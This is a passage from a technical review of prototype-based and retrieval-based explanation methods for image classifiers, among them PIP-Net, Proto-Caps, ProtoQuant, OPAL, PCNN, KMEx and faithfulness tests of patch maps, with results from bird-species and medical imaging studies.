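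Replacing a prototype's vector with the encoding of a real training patch makes the picture and vector agree, but it also ties the prototype to the peculiarities of one image. If the encoding includes the twig behind a sparrow's head, the twig affects how well other images match the prototype. Several prototypes of a class can also come from the same photograph. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes BRAIxProtoPNet++, a mammography network that takes each prototype from a different training image to keep the set varied.

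### Showing many patches instead of one

Even an exact picture of a prototype can be ambiguous. A patch with a red wing tip could stand for the colour, the shape of the feathers or the blurred leaves behind them. Showing several patches that activate the same prototype lets the user look for what they have in common.

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, use clip-art scenes to illustrate how showing a prototype as a single patch can mislead. The children in the scenes are happy if there is a sun or a dog. Losses like ProtoPNet's encourage patches to lie near a prototype of their class, whatever the patches look like, so one prototype could come to represent both the sun and the dog. If the single projected patch showed the sun, the user would not learn that the prototype also represents the dog. A row of ten patches would probably include both.

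PIP-Net tries to prevent such mixtures as well as display them. Each output channel of its encoder serves as a prototype, so it stores no separate prototype vectors. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny encoder, it has 768 prototypes. At each location in the grid, a softmax converts the channel values into shares that add up to one, so a larger share for one prototype leaves less for the others. A prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its largest share anywhere in the image. The total for a class is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by its weight for that class. The weights are never negative, so a prototype can only add evidence for a class, as *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-ray classification, points out.

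Nauta and colleagues first train the prototypes without class labels. They make two altered versions of each image that a person would still see as the same picture, and compare how each patch is divided among the prototypes in the two versions, written as shares z′ and z″. The alignment loss is the average of −log(z′ · z″) over the patches. If both versions split a patch evenly between two prototypes, the loss for that patch is −log 0.5 = 0.69. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both versions reduce it to −log 0.82 = 0.20, and it reaches zero only when both versions assign the whole patch to the same prototype. The network could reach zero by assigning every patch to a single prototype, so another term requires every prototype to appear at least once in each batch of images. They then train with class labels, using a loss that shrinks the weights of irrelevant prototypes to zero.

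On the 200 bird species, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy with 495 prototypes, and on average only four of them supported the predicted class. Nauta and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2% with 2,000 prototypes. If an image contains none of the parts PIP-Net has learned, all its class totals stay near zero and it can decline to answer. A version trained on cats and dogs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs, wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs.

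They also measured purity, the extent to which the ten patches that most activate a prototype contain the same annotated body part. On test images, PIP-Net scored 0.93 and ProtoPNet, which used a ResNet encoder, scored 0.46. With a ResNet, PIP-Net scored 0.65. PIP-Net also uses a 26 × 26 grid with ConvNeXt-Tiny, much finer than the standard 7 × 7. When Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, gave PIP-Net the standard grid and froze most or all of its encoder, its purity dropped to 0.34. PIP-Net's training method therefore explains only part of its original lead over ProtoPNet.

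Rows of patches help check any network of this type. Nauta and colleagues drew them for ProtoPNet and found that some of its prototypes were coherent, some were hard to interpret, and two were duplicates. Chen and colleagues similarly used each prototype's nearest patches to check it. If those patches come from a mix of species, the prototype usually represents background, and their procedure can remove it automatically.

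No single patch in the row is the prototype, so the user has to work out what the patches share. The ten strongest matches may also look more alike than the weaker ones that still add to class totals. Nauta and colleagues partly addressed this concern by counting every patch with a presence score above 0.5 on a set of 158 everyday classes, and purity was still 92%. Accuracy on that set was 85%, compared with 91% for an ordinary ConvNeXt. Purity is also a narrow test of whether people understand a prototype. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, users often encounter prototypes in its explanations that are conceptually unclear.

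### Both kinds of projection on the same lung nodules

These systems differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show how projection affects accuracy. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison by training one medical network, *Proto-Caps*, with each kind of projection. The 2023 paper on Proto-Caps described projection that replaces the learned prototypes, whereas the main experiments in the 2025 article use projection only for display.

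The images are CT slices of lung nodules, 32 × 32 pixels each, from a public collection in which up to four radiologists rated every nodule. They rated malignancy and eight visual attributes, such as roundness, sharpness of the margin and spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge), mostly on a scale from 1 to 5. The encoder is a capsule network, which outputs several short vectors instead of one long one. Proto-Caps has eight capsules, each trained to predict one attribute.

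Each capsule has its own prototypes, which the network learns with cluster and separation losses modelled on ProtoPNet's. These losses group the vectors by attribute score instead of by diagnosis. Each score of each attribute has 16 prototypes, for a total of 8 × 5 × 16 = 640. At each projection step, the display-only and replacing versions both save the picture and ratings of the training nodule nearest to each prototype. The replacing version also overwrites the prototype with that nodule's vector.

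To assess a new scan, the network finds the nearest prototype for each of the eight capsules. It computes malignancy from those eight prototype vectors, not the scan's own vectors, so two scans matched to the same eight prototypes get the same malignancy prediction. The attribute scores come from the saved ratings of the real nodules shown on screen. This is true even in the display-only version, where the malignancy prediction still comes from the learned vectors.

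Gallée and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was within one point of the radiologists' rating. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent over five splits of the data, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Numbers per capsule | Projection | Malignancy | Mean over attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Display-only | 93.1 (0.9) | 92.2 (2.4) |
| 16 | Replacing | 93.3 (1.2) | 92.5 (2.4) |
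| 8 | Display-only | 93.3 (0.9) | 92.3 (2.2) |
| 8 | Replacing | 90.5 (2.1) | 92.9 (1.7) |

With 16 numbers per capsule, the choice of projection made no measurable difference. With eight, replacement lowered malignancy accuracy by 2.8 points but didn't harm the attribute scores. The drop is larger than the variation between splits, but five splits of one dataset are weak evidence for a general rule. The display-only version reached 93.5% with only two numbers per capsule, so short vectors are not a problem in themselves. Replacement may lower accuracy because a short vector has less room for both what the malignancy layer needs and one nodule's peculiarities. Gallée and colleagues did not test replacement at other lengths, so their results don't show whether the drop grows as the vectors get shorter.

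After the first replacement, training accuracy was higher than with display-only projection, because the prototypes moved to real examples at once instead of gradually. This advantage did not last to the end of training, and Gallée and colleagues recommend display-only projection on the basis of accuracy. A developer who cares more about showing exactly what the network compared could reasonably choose replacement with 16 numbers per capsule, where it did not reduce accuracy.

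With 16 prototypes per score, the network used 311 of its 640 prototypes across all the test images, so about half the pictures someone might study to understand the model played no part in any test prediction. With four per score it used 107 of 160, and with 32 it used 418 of 1,280, while malignancy accuracy stayed between 92.9% and 93.4%. Gallée and colleagues still prefer 16 per score to four, because a more varied set gives a closer match for an individual scan.

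The Proto-Caps study also tried to test whether the attributes drive the malignancy prediction. A simple statistical model, given only which attribute predictions were correct, predicted with 94.1% accuracy whether the malignancy prediction was correct. But malignancy predictions were correct 93.1% of the time, so if both figures use the same criterion, always guessing "correct" would do almost as well. In another test, the weights that predict attributes correlated moderately (0.62) with those that predict malignancy. The network doesn't use its attribute-predicting weights after training, so this result is better evidence of what the capsules contain than of how the network reaches a particular prediction. The better argument for Proto-Caps is its design, in which the malignancy prediction can depend only on the eight chosen prototypes.

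### Codebooks and fixed axes

Two designs from 2026 are meant to avoid changing the prototypes and the encoder at the same time. ProtoQuant, by Janusz and colleagues, freezes an existing encoder and learns only a codebook, a list of vectors that serve as prototypes. It assigns each training patch z to the code c with the highest cosine similarity to z, and training moves the codes to reduce the average of ‖z − c‖². A classification layer like PIP-Net's then turns the codes' presence scores into class totals.

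The codes Janusz and colleagues use are normally learned averages that match no training patch exactly, because for a fixed assignment of patches to codes, the average squared distance is smallest when each code is the mean of its patches. The user sees the several training patches nearest to a code. This is display-only projection, which ties the codes to real images less closely than ProtoPNet does by replacing each prototype with a training patch. Janusz and colleagues still describe the codes as grounded in the training data, and they say PIP-Net's prototypes lack such grounding.

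ProtoQuant still performs well. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it scored 87.6% on the birds, against 88.4% for the ordinary classifier and 84.3% for PIP-Net. With a ResNet-50 encoder, it reached 77.9% on ImageNet, three points below the ordinary network. Most earlier part-prototype networks could not handle ImageNet's 1,000 classes well. In a stability test that altered part of the image, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, while ProtoQuant's fell only from 87.9% to 86.2%, though some of that difference may come from the encoder.

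Freezing the encoder makes the model's explanations harder to read. When Janusz and colleagues limited each bird species to its ten most important prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, so the full model spreads its evidence over far more prototypes than a user could inspect. Fine-tuning the reduced model brought accuracy back to 86.1% while keeping its explanations short enough for a person to read. The codes' purity was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's.

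*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes the prototypes before training begins. Each prototype is one axis of the latent space, at right angles to all the others, and each class owns five axes, so the space has 1,000 dimensions for 200 bird species. The encoder learns which visual feature to place on which axis. As in PIP-Net, the prototypes compete for every patch, and the network keeps each prototype's highest value across patches. Each class also has an anchor, the direction that weights its five axes equally. The network scales the vector of highest values to length one and picks the class with the nearest anchor.

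An image lies closer to its species' anchor when it shows evidence of several parts. If it activates all five of the species' axes equally, and no others, its distance from the anchor is 0. If it activates only one of the five, the distance is 1.05, and if it activates none of them, 1.41. Because the anchors are fixed, OPAL needs no cluster or separation losses and no projection, and it can train in a single stage with cross-entropy. To explain a prediction, OPAL marks the patch that produced each of the five values and shows patches from other images of the class that activated the same axis. Only this display connects the prototypes to real images, since the prototypes would be the same for any training set.

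Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL with ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 85.6% on birds, 90.3% on cars and 86.9% on dog breeds, compared with 84.2%, 87.8% and 85.3% for the ordinary classifier. They present OPAL as improving both accuracy and interpretability. But in Janusz and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary classifier with the same encoder design scored 88.4%, 92.4% and 92.0%. These scores are higher than OPAL's on all three, so OPAL's apparent gain probably depends on how well the comparison network was trained.

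In ablations, adding the fixed axes raised accuracy by about four points on average across matched versions of the network. Removing the competition between prototypes lowered accuracy on birds to 82.0% but slightly raised it on pets and dogs. Carretero and colleagues keep the competition because without it the prototypes became redundant, a form of prototype collapse. OPAL gives every class the same number of prototypes and does not let classes share them, so if two species have the same black cap, the network has to learn it twice, on separate axes.

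## Real cases retrieved from the training set

Retrieval searches the training set for the images nearest to the query in latent space, so it needs no decoder or projection.

### Cases for a query and cases for a class

Real images can also serve as a fixed summary of a class. The simplest summary is the medoid, the member of the class whose distances to the other members have the smallest sum. Among the three malignant scans in the earlier example, the sums are 4.11 for M2, 5.45 for M3 and 6.72 for M1, so M2 is the medoid. The benign medoid is B2. Projection picked the same two scans, which is no coincidence. For a candidate image with vector x, in a class of n images whose average is μ:

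Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖² = Σⱼ ‖μ − xⱼ‖² + n‖x − μ‖²

Only the last term depends on the candidate, so with squared distances the medoid is always the real image nearest to the class average. With unsquared distances, the medoid can be a different image.

A varied class needs several representatives. The k-medoids method picks the k images that minimize the total distance from each member to its nearest pick. Covering methods set a radius and look for the fewest images that put every member within that radius of at least one pick. At a radius of 2, M2 covers M3 but not M1, so the malignant class needs M1 as well. Other methods pick images whose vectors are distributed like those of the whole class, and some add "criticisms", which are images that the chosen set represents badly.

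None of these selections depends on the query. The malignant medoid is M2 for every query, while retrieval returns M1 for the query at (3.6, 1.2) and would return M3 for one at (8, 3). Medoids therefore suit global explanations, while retrieved cases suit local ones. A retrieved case can also be atypical of its class, as M1 is.

### The nearest-neighbour search

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pass every training image through the encoder once, and store its vector with the image and its label.
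2. Encode the query with the same encoder.
3. Compute the distance from the query's vector to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and keep the k nearest images.

A classifier can also choose the query's label by a vote among the labels of those k images. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built such a classifier on ResNet-50 in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. They averaged the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional layer over the 7 × 7 grid to get 2,048 numbers per image, and compared images by cosine distance. Of the four values of k they tried, 20 worked best. The classifier labelled 74.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1% for ResNet-50's own final layer, and 85.5% of the bird photographs, against 85.8%.

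The encoder mattered far more than the voting. Those bird results came from an encoder first trained on wildlife photographs. With an encoder trained on ImageNet's everyday categories, the same search scored only 54.7%, so a user would often have seen neighbours of the wrong species.

Developers usually take the vector from a late layer, where the features relate most closely to the classes. Averaging over the grid can hide small findings, since a lesion that fills one cell of 49 contributes about 2% of the average. Taking the maximum of each feature preserves a strong local response but ignores how widespread it is. *nnFoundation* (2026), a paper on encoders for three-dimensional radiology scans, tries average, maximum, median and standard-deviation pooling with different crops of the scan, and reports the best combination for each encoder. A hospital would have to choose its combination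 in advance, so its results might be worse.

The distance can also account for how the classifier uses each feature. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, describe COLE-HP, which multiplies each feature by its weight towards the predicted class before searching, so features with no weight don't affect which neighbours appear. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested several similarity measures against three minimum requirements. Some did poorly, and the cosine similarity between loss gradients did best. A loss gradient lists how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters, so two images count as similar if training on them would change its parameters in similar directions. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so a full gradient takes much more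 storage than 2,048 features.

Ordinary feature vectors take up little storage. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so at 2,048 four-byte numbers per image, their vectors take up about 10.5 gigabytes. The vectors for the 5,994 bird training images need only 49 megabytes. An exhaustive search of the ImageNet vectors takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per query, but approximate search methods reduce that. The system must also keep the images themselves, which is a privacy problem if they are patients' scans. However, a developer can add or remove cases without retraining the encoder.

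### Neighbours that vote and neighbours looked up afterwards

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier uses the images it retrieves to determine the label. In what Ford and Keane call a twin system, a neural network determines the label and a nearest-neighbour search then finds images to show beside it. The two can look identical on screen, but in a twin system it is an open question whether the retrieved images reflect the network's decision.

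An explanation can be one-sided even when it shows only neighbours that voted. Nguyen and colleagues' display showed up to five of the 20 voters, all from the predicted class. For the six lesion scans, a classifier with k = 3 would label the query benign by two votes to one, and the display would show B2 and B3. It would leave out M1, the nearest scan, and the only sign of disagreement would be a confidence score of 67%.

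### Marking the patches that match

A whole photograph also doesn't show users which part of it mattered. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour vote labelled an ibex as a parachute because the neighbours had the same clouds and blue sky. Their visual-correspondence classifiers take the 50 nearest images, re-rank them by comparing patches, and choose the label by a vote among the top 20. Only five pairs of patches count towards each comparison, and the display outlines them.

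The two versions differ in how they pair patches. EMD-Corr computes the earth mover's distance, which treats the patches of one image as piles of earth and finds the way to move them onto the patches of the other with the least work. Of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs, it keeps the five with the largest flows. CHM-Corr first uses a separate network to find a counterpart for each patch of the query. It then discards the less important patches and adds up the five highest similarities.

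The second ranking helped slightly on unusual images. On photographs with a sticker designed to make ResNet-50 classify them as toasters, ResNet-50 scored 55.0%, the plain vote 59.3%, EMD-Corr 59.4% and CHM-Corr 59.9%, so most of the gain over ResNet-50 came from voting. On the birds, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr both scored lower than the plain vote. Replacing CHM-Corr's patches with five body parts that ornithologists use, such as the beak and tail, reduced accuracy from 83.3% to 81.5%, so the patches that helped the classifier were not just the ones an expert would choose.

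Nguyen and colleagues then tested the displays on lay users recruited online and received 354 submissions for ImageNet and 355 for birds. Each user saw 30 images with the classifier's label and confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Half of the classifier's labels in the test set were wrong. The table shows the users' mean accuracy in per cent.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Birds |
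|---|---|---|
| Nothing more (ResNet-50) | 81.6 | 65.5 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 75.8 | 64.8 |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, patches marked | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| EMD-Corr neighbours, no marks | 77.7 | 64.1 |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, patches marked | 77.2 | 69.7 |
| CHM-Corr neighbours, no marks | 77.6 | 65.7 |

On bird images, users who saw marked patches did better than users who saw any other display, and the differences were statistically significant. On ImageNet, whose categories most people already know, marking the patches made no significant difference, and users who saw no examples did best. The groups checked different classifiers on different images, so only the comparisons with and without marks isolate the effect of the display.

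Plain neighbours made users too trusting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because the neighbours look like the query as a whole whether or not the label is right. On birds, users rejected 33.2% of wrong labels when they saw plain neighbours, 41.2% when they saw no examples and 53.5% with CHM-Corr. However, CHM-Corr users also accepted fewer correct labels than users without examples (86.0% against 89.9%).

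### Neighbours can change what people see

In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 online participants to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as baseball. The classifier extracts 4,096 features with a neural network and passes them to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. To find a picture's neighbours, the researchers compressed the features into a two-dimensional map and took the four closest images on it. The classifier did not use the map, so the researchers were looking up these neighbours after the fact.

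Participants predicted the classifier's answers for three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the actual answer after each one. The experimental group saw neighbours in the second and third blocks, and the control group never did. Both groups averaged about 12 correct predictions in the first block. In the third, the experimental group averaged 14.3 and the control group 12.8. The difference is clear, but the classifier was right on 14 pictures in every block, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14. Neighbours helped most on pictures where their true class matched the classifier's answer and tended to hurt where it didn't, which suggests that participants treated each neighbour as a vote for its own class.

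Participants also judged for themselves whether each picture showed baseball. The control group was right about 98% of the time in every block. The experimental group was right 98.9% of the time before it saw any neighbours, then 92.4% and 93.4% of the time with them. For one picture, accuracy was 56% with neighbours and 99% without. Glasgow and colleagues deliberately chose pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use. But the participants were adults judging a familiar sport, and people may be easier to sway when they are less sure what they are looking at.

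### One neighbour from each probable class

If neighbours from the predicted class make a wrong label look right, the display could also include images from other likely classes. *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours; Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows the nearest training image from each of the classifier's most probable classes. A user checking the label "Caspian tern" then also sees an elegant tern, and may notice that it matches the photo better.

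The same neighbours can be used to correct the classifier's output while the classifier stays frozen. A second network, the comparator, pairs the query with the nearest image from each of the ten most probable classes and scores how likely each pair is to show the same class. The system multiplies each score by the classifier's original probability for that class. Suppose the classifier gives Caspian tern 0.5 and elegant tern 0.4, and the comparator's scores are 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.15 and 0.36, so the label changes to elegant tern.

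On birds, this raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. With encoders of the same type, the gains were 1.3 points on cars and 0.5 on dogs. The comparator needed training. When Nguyen and colleagues ranked the candidate classes by the trained comparator's scores alone, accuracy was 87.7%, but it fell to 60.2% when they used cosine similarity in the classifier's own latent space. Distances in that space evidently separate lookalike species poorly, even though the classifier does well. The whole system took about 7.3 times as long per image as the classifier alone. The comparator is also a neural network, so its scores need explaining too.

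The researchers recruited lay people from their own institution for the user study. Each participant saw 30 bird images, and with each image, 33 people saw five neighbours from the predicted class while the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes. Again, half of the labels in the test set were wrong.

| Measure | Predicted class only | Five probable classes |
|---|---|---|
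| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |

The ten-point gain depends on how many labels are wrong. In normal use the system mislabels about 11% of birds. If users behaved as they did in the study, those with the PCNN display would catch about 31 more errors per 1,000 birds than users who saw only the predicted class, but would also reject about 99 more correct labels. Their accuracy would be 76%, compared with 83% for the other group. The PCNN display would be better only if more than about 29% of labels were wrong, or if missing an error did much more harm than doubting a correct label. The latter may well be true in medicine, but this study doesn't test it.

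Ford and Keane instead tried showing more typical members of the predicted class. They recruited 98 people online to judge a classifier's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script chosen because the participants would not know it. One group saw three neighbours found by COLE-HP, and the other saw three images chosen by Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection (FGNS). FGNS finds the regions that matter most for a class and picks the three training images closest to the class's median picture in those regions. The ranking formula uses the median picture and the candidate but not the query. Taken literally, it would choose the same three images for every query with the same predicted label, so FGNS is closer to choosing medoids than to retrieval.

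The typical images helped people notice wrong labels. Participants rated how correct each label seemed on a five-point scale. Wrong labels averaged 2.49 with FGNS and 2.83 with ordinary neighbours, while correct labels averaged 4.33 and 4.35. Participants with FGNS judged 70% of labels correctly and took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for those with ordinary neighbours. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ significantly. Unlike PCNN, FGNS improved error detection without making people noticeably more doubtful of correct labels. However, Ford and Keane tested FGNS only on clean, centred digits. A pixel-by-pixel median of these still looks like a digit, but a median of unaligned photographs would probably be blurred.

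### KMEx, between learning and retrieval

An existing classifier can also be converted into a prototype model, which avoids both storing every case and training a new network. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2024), from the group that built ProtoVAE, does this with a method called KMEx (K-Means Explainer). KMEx keeps the trained encoder frozen, runs k-means clustering on the encoder's vectors for the training images of each class, and uses the cluster averages as prototypes. It then replaces the final layer with a rule that gives each query the class of its nearest prototype. It uses display-only projection to picture the prototypes.

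The number of prototypes per class determines how much KMEx resembles retrieval. With one per class, the prototypes are the same averages of the six lesion scans as before, and KMEx still narrowly classifies the query as malignant. With two per class, k-means puts M1 in its own cluster and groups M2 with M3. The query is then 0.45 from the nearest malignant prototype and 2.12 from the nearest benign one. With three per class, every scan is its own prototype, and KMEx becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1.

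Gautam and colleagues report that KMEx matches the accuracy of the original classifiers on various datasets. They expect this when the encoder already separates the classes well. KMEx would likely be less accurate if the classes were poorly separated, because it can't move the encoded images. KMEx also calculates labels differently from the original final layer, so its explanations apply to the converted classifier, which may disagree with the original on some images.

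They also found that most existing prototype networks contain "ghost" prototypes, which never determine a prediction. Roughly half of Proto-Caps' prototypes went unused on its test images. KMEx prototypes are less likely to go unused, because each one starts as the centre of a group of real training images.

### Retrieving similar scans in 2026

A retrieved scan is useful only if the images the encoder treats as similar are also medically similar. *MedHEB* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested eight public encoders on 107 retrieval tasks from 54 datasets. In 20 of these tasks, both the query and the candidates are images or scans, and a correct match shares the query's class, diagnosis or anatomy label. On these 20 tasks, the best public encoder, MedImageInsight, ranked a correct match first for 44.7% of queries on average. Medical training did not always help. MedSigLIP, a medical version of the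 general encoder SigLIP, scored 19.7%, while SigLIP scored 31.4%.

MedEmb, an encoder that the researchers trained on the benchmark's own training data, reached 54.4%. Matching different kinds of scan from the same patient, such as a CT and an MRI, was much harder. The best public encoder succeeded for 10.7% of queries and MedEmb for 20.3%. The encoders were also weak on three-dimensional scans across the benchmark. They received 64 evenly spaced slices of each scan, and a small finding may appear on only a few of them.

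These scores may understate how useful the results are, because each query has only one designated correct match and other candidates may be just as relevant. Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a second test, using chest X-rays from one collection as queries and X-rays from another as candidates. They graded each candidate by how many of 14 possible labels it shared with the query. MedEmb's first result counted as relevant for 63.7% of queries, compared with 54.7% for the best general encoder tested. A clinician also compared the two models' top three results for 530 queries of all types, without knowing which model had produced them. The clinician preferred MedEmb's results in 49.1% of cases and the general encoder's in 23.0%, with no preference in the rest. These comparisons do not show whether either model would help with a diagnosis.

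The design of the test also affects which images count as similar. For breast scans, *nnFoundation* groups tumours into three stages by volume, so a match has a tumour of similar size. It takes its tumour-free scans from the same dataset as the scans with tumours. The benchmark it extends took them from a different dataset, so an encoder could score well by recognising a scan's source instead of the tumour.

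Large collections of known matches between different patients have been scarce. *A dataset of clinically similar image pairs from citation-linked case reports* (Shmueli, Bressem and Hope, 2026) introduces PMC-PaIR, which has 86,144 image pairs from 56,013 published case reports. Doctors who describe an unusual patient often cite earlier reports of similar patients, and the dataset is built from these citations. For each pair of linked reports, language models work out why one cites the other, write and answer questions comparing the two cases, and use the answers to match figures by their captions. Matched images must share the type of scan, the body region and the type of abnormality. The models read only text, so the matches do not depend on any image encoder's measure of similarity.

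A medical physicist and a resident physician reviewed 163 random pairs and agreed that 147 (90.2%) matched and six were borderline. The ten mismatches were in the type of scan or the body region, never the diagnosis. On a sample of 50 pairs of linked reports, the question-based procedure found 25 correct image pairs and no wrong ones, while a model asked to match figures directly from the full articles found 12 correct pairs and two wrong ones.

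Shmueli and colleagues used the pairs to test BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on figures and captions from medical articles. They used each of 8,096 test images as a query to search nearly all the others. BiomedCLIP returned a known match in its first ten results for 21.5% of queries before further training and 28.3% after training on PMC-PaIR. The median rank of the first match improved from 65 to 37. Adding a short description of the finding to the query raised the success rate after training to 43.0%. The description came from the dataset's annotations, so this result applies to a doctor who can already name the finding. The image-only test is closer to the situation of someone who wants help identifying it.

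These queries are hard because journals tend to publish rare or puzzling cases. The test also counts only known matches, so to look for others, Bressem, a radiologist and co-author of the paper, reviewed the first five results for 17 CT queries about the heart or blood vessels. The model had the text descriptions as well as the images. For 12 of the 17 queries, at least one result showed the same diagnosis, and for 11, at least one result matched in diagnosis, body region and type of scan.

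## Whether the example shown reflects the decision

An example can look convincing and have nothing to do with the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier labels a lesion malignant because of a mark that one scanner leaves in the corner of its images, and separate software then finds an old scan with a lesion of the same shape. A doctor would agree that the two lesions look alike, but the example is not a faithful explanation, because the lesion's shape did not affect the label.

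An example can also look irrelevant even though it produced the decision. Suppose the classifier copies the label of the nearest stored scan, and that scan is nearest only because it has the same mark as the new one. The stored scan determined the label, so showing it is faithful, but the doctor sees two lesions with nothing in common.

Researchers can test faithfulness with the model alone, by changing the input or the stored examples and checking how the scores change. Testing similarity also requires people, or at least changes to an image that people would not notice.

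### The box around a patch

ProtoPNet explains a match by drawing a box on the new image and another on a training image. Projection replaces each prototype with a vector from a training image. This ensures that the network compares the new image with that vector, but it doesn't ensure that the boxes are in the right place. ProtoPNet places them by enlarging its 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the image, as if each cell depended only on the part of the image beneath it. But each layer of a deep network mixes neighbouring positions, so a single cell may depend on the whole image.

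Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, use a tiny network to prove that the box can mark entirely the wrong place. The input has 3 × 3 pixels, and only the top-left one is lit. The first layer shifts the image one pixel down and one to the right, moving the lit pixel to the centre. The second layer makes the same shift and keeps only every other row and column, so the lit pixel ends up in the bottom-right cell of a 2 × 2 grid. Enlarging that grid to the size of the image puts the box at the bottom right, where the input was dark. An error this large is unlikely in a trained network, but nothing in the architecture prevents it.

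In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured the problem in trained networks. They covered the pixels that a map ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. If a map marks the right pixels, the score should fall quickly. They compared the enlarged grid with two maps that trace the score back through the network. SmoothGrads averages the score's gradient over noisy copies of the image, and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) passes the score backwards layer by layer.

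Covering the pixels highlighted by the enlarged grid, the usual display, left ProtoTree's matches on bird photographs with an average of 95% of their score, compared with 82% for SmoothGrads and 65% for PRP. The pixels in the usual display therefore hardly mattered to the match. The gap was smaller for ProtoPNet, which kept 71% with the enlarged grid and about 60% with PRP. Its photographs were cropped to the bird, so even a badly placed box would probably contain something relevant.

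The misplaced boxes also made the networks look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its most important pixels fell on the bird. When patches were located with the enlarged grid, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of the matching patches in test images counted as background. Both figures fell to 0.5% with PRP, which left only one background prototype, but to 8.7% and 14.5% with SmoothGrads, so the size of the correction depends on the map. The 5% threshold is lenient, since a patch could pass with most of its important pixels on a branch. Still, a developer who relied on the usual display might have discarded a third of the prototypes as background, most of them wrongly.

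The same imprecision can hide a real bias, such as a network's reliance on a watermark. Replacing the map is an easy repair because it needs no retraining, but it doesn't always make the explanation easier to understand. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that PRP tended to highlight nearby edges. For the red-breasted merganser, a duck, it marked the beak while the prototype's box showed the back of the head. In their judgment, PRP did not conclusively improve interpretability.

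### Sharing the score among the pixels

Wolf and colleagues apply a stricter standard, calling a map faithful only if it satisfies a list of axioms. For example, a pixel with no effect must get no credit, and the credits must add up to the change in score that they explain. ProtoPNet's maps violate both axioms, and cropping them to the top 5% of values also removes pixels that did have an effect.

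Their alternative, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are pixels and the result is the squared distance to a prototype. If P is the set of all pixels and f(S) is the distance when only the pixels in S are visible, the credit for pixel i is:

ψᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

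A pixel's credit is the average change in distance from revealing it, taken over every order in which the pixels could be revealed. Suppose an image has only two regions, a beak and some grass. The distance is 10 with both hidden, 4 with only the beak visible, 8 with only the grass visible and 1 with both visible. Revealing the beak lowers the distance by 6 if it comes first and by 7 if it comes second, so its credit is 6.5. The grass gets the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5. The two credits add up to 9, the full drop from 10 to 1.

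ProtoPFaith approximates Shapley values because computing them exactly for a real image would take too many calculations. It also removes the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score and limits the range of the encoder's output, so its maps explain a slightly modified network.

ProtoPNet's maps usually marked one small spot, while the new ProtoPFaith maps covered most of the bird's head and body and a good deal of background. On chest X-rays, ProtoPNet placed almost all the pneumonia prototypes in the background. ProtoPFaith's maps covered parts of the lungs, but every prototype also included general anatomy such as the heart and spine. If ProtoPFaith's maps are right, the prototypes are not the compact parts that the boxes suggested.

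Wolf and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured the effect on the distance. ProtoPFaith's score was more than 1,000 times ProtoPNet's on birds, dogs and X-rays. The result agrees in direction with Xu-Darme and colleagues' findings, but the ratio is so large partly because ProtoPNet's scores were almost zero. The test also favours Shapley values, which average the effect of hiding pixels.

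In another X-ray network, the prototypes of each class seemed to collapse into near-copies of one another, yet its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on healthy and pneumonia images) was 79.8%. ProtoPNet's loss does not require prototypes of the same class to differ. Showing several collapsed prototypes would make one comparison look like several pieces of evidence, and this problem would not be detectable from the accuracy.

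### Changing the image outside the box

A developer could also train the network so that the usual box becomes more accurate. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) provide a test of the box's accuracy and a way to improve it. For each bird photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score and altered only the pixels outside its box to lower that score as much as possible. If the score depended only on what was inside the box, it would not change.

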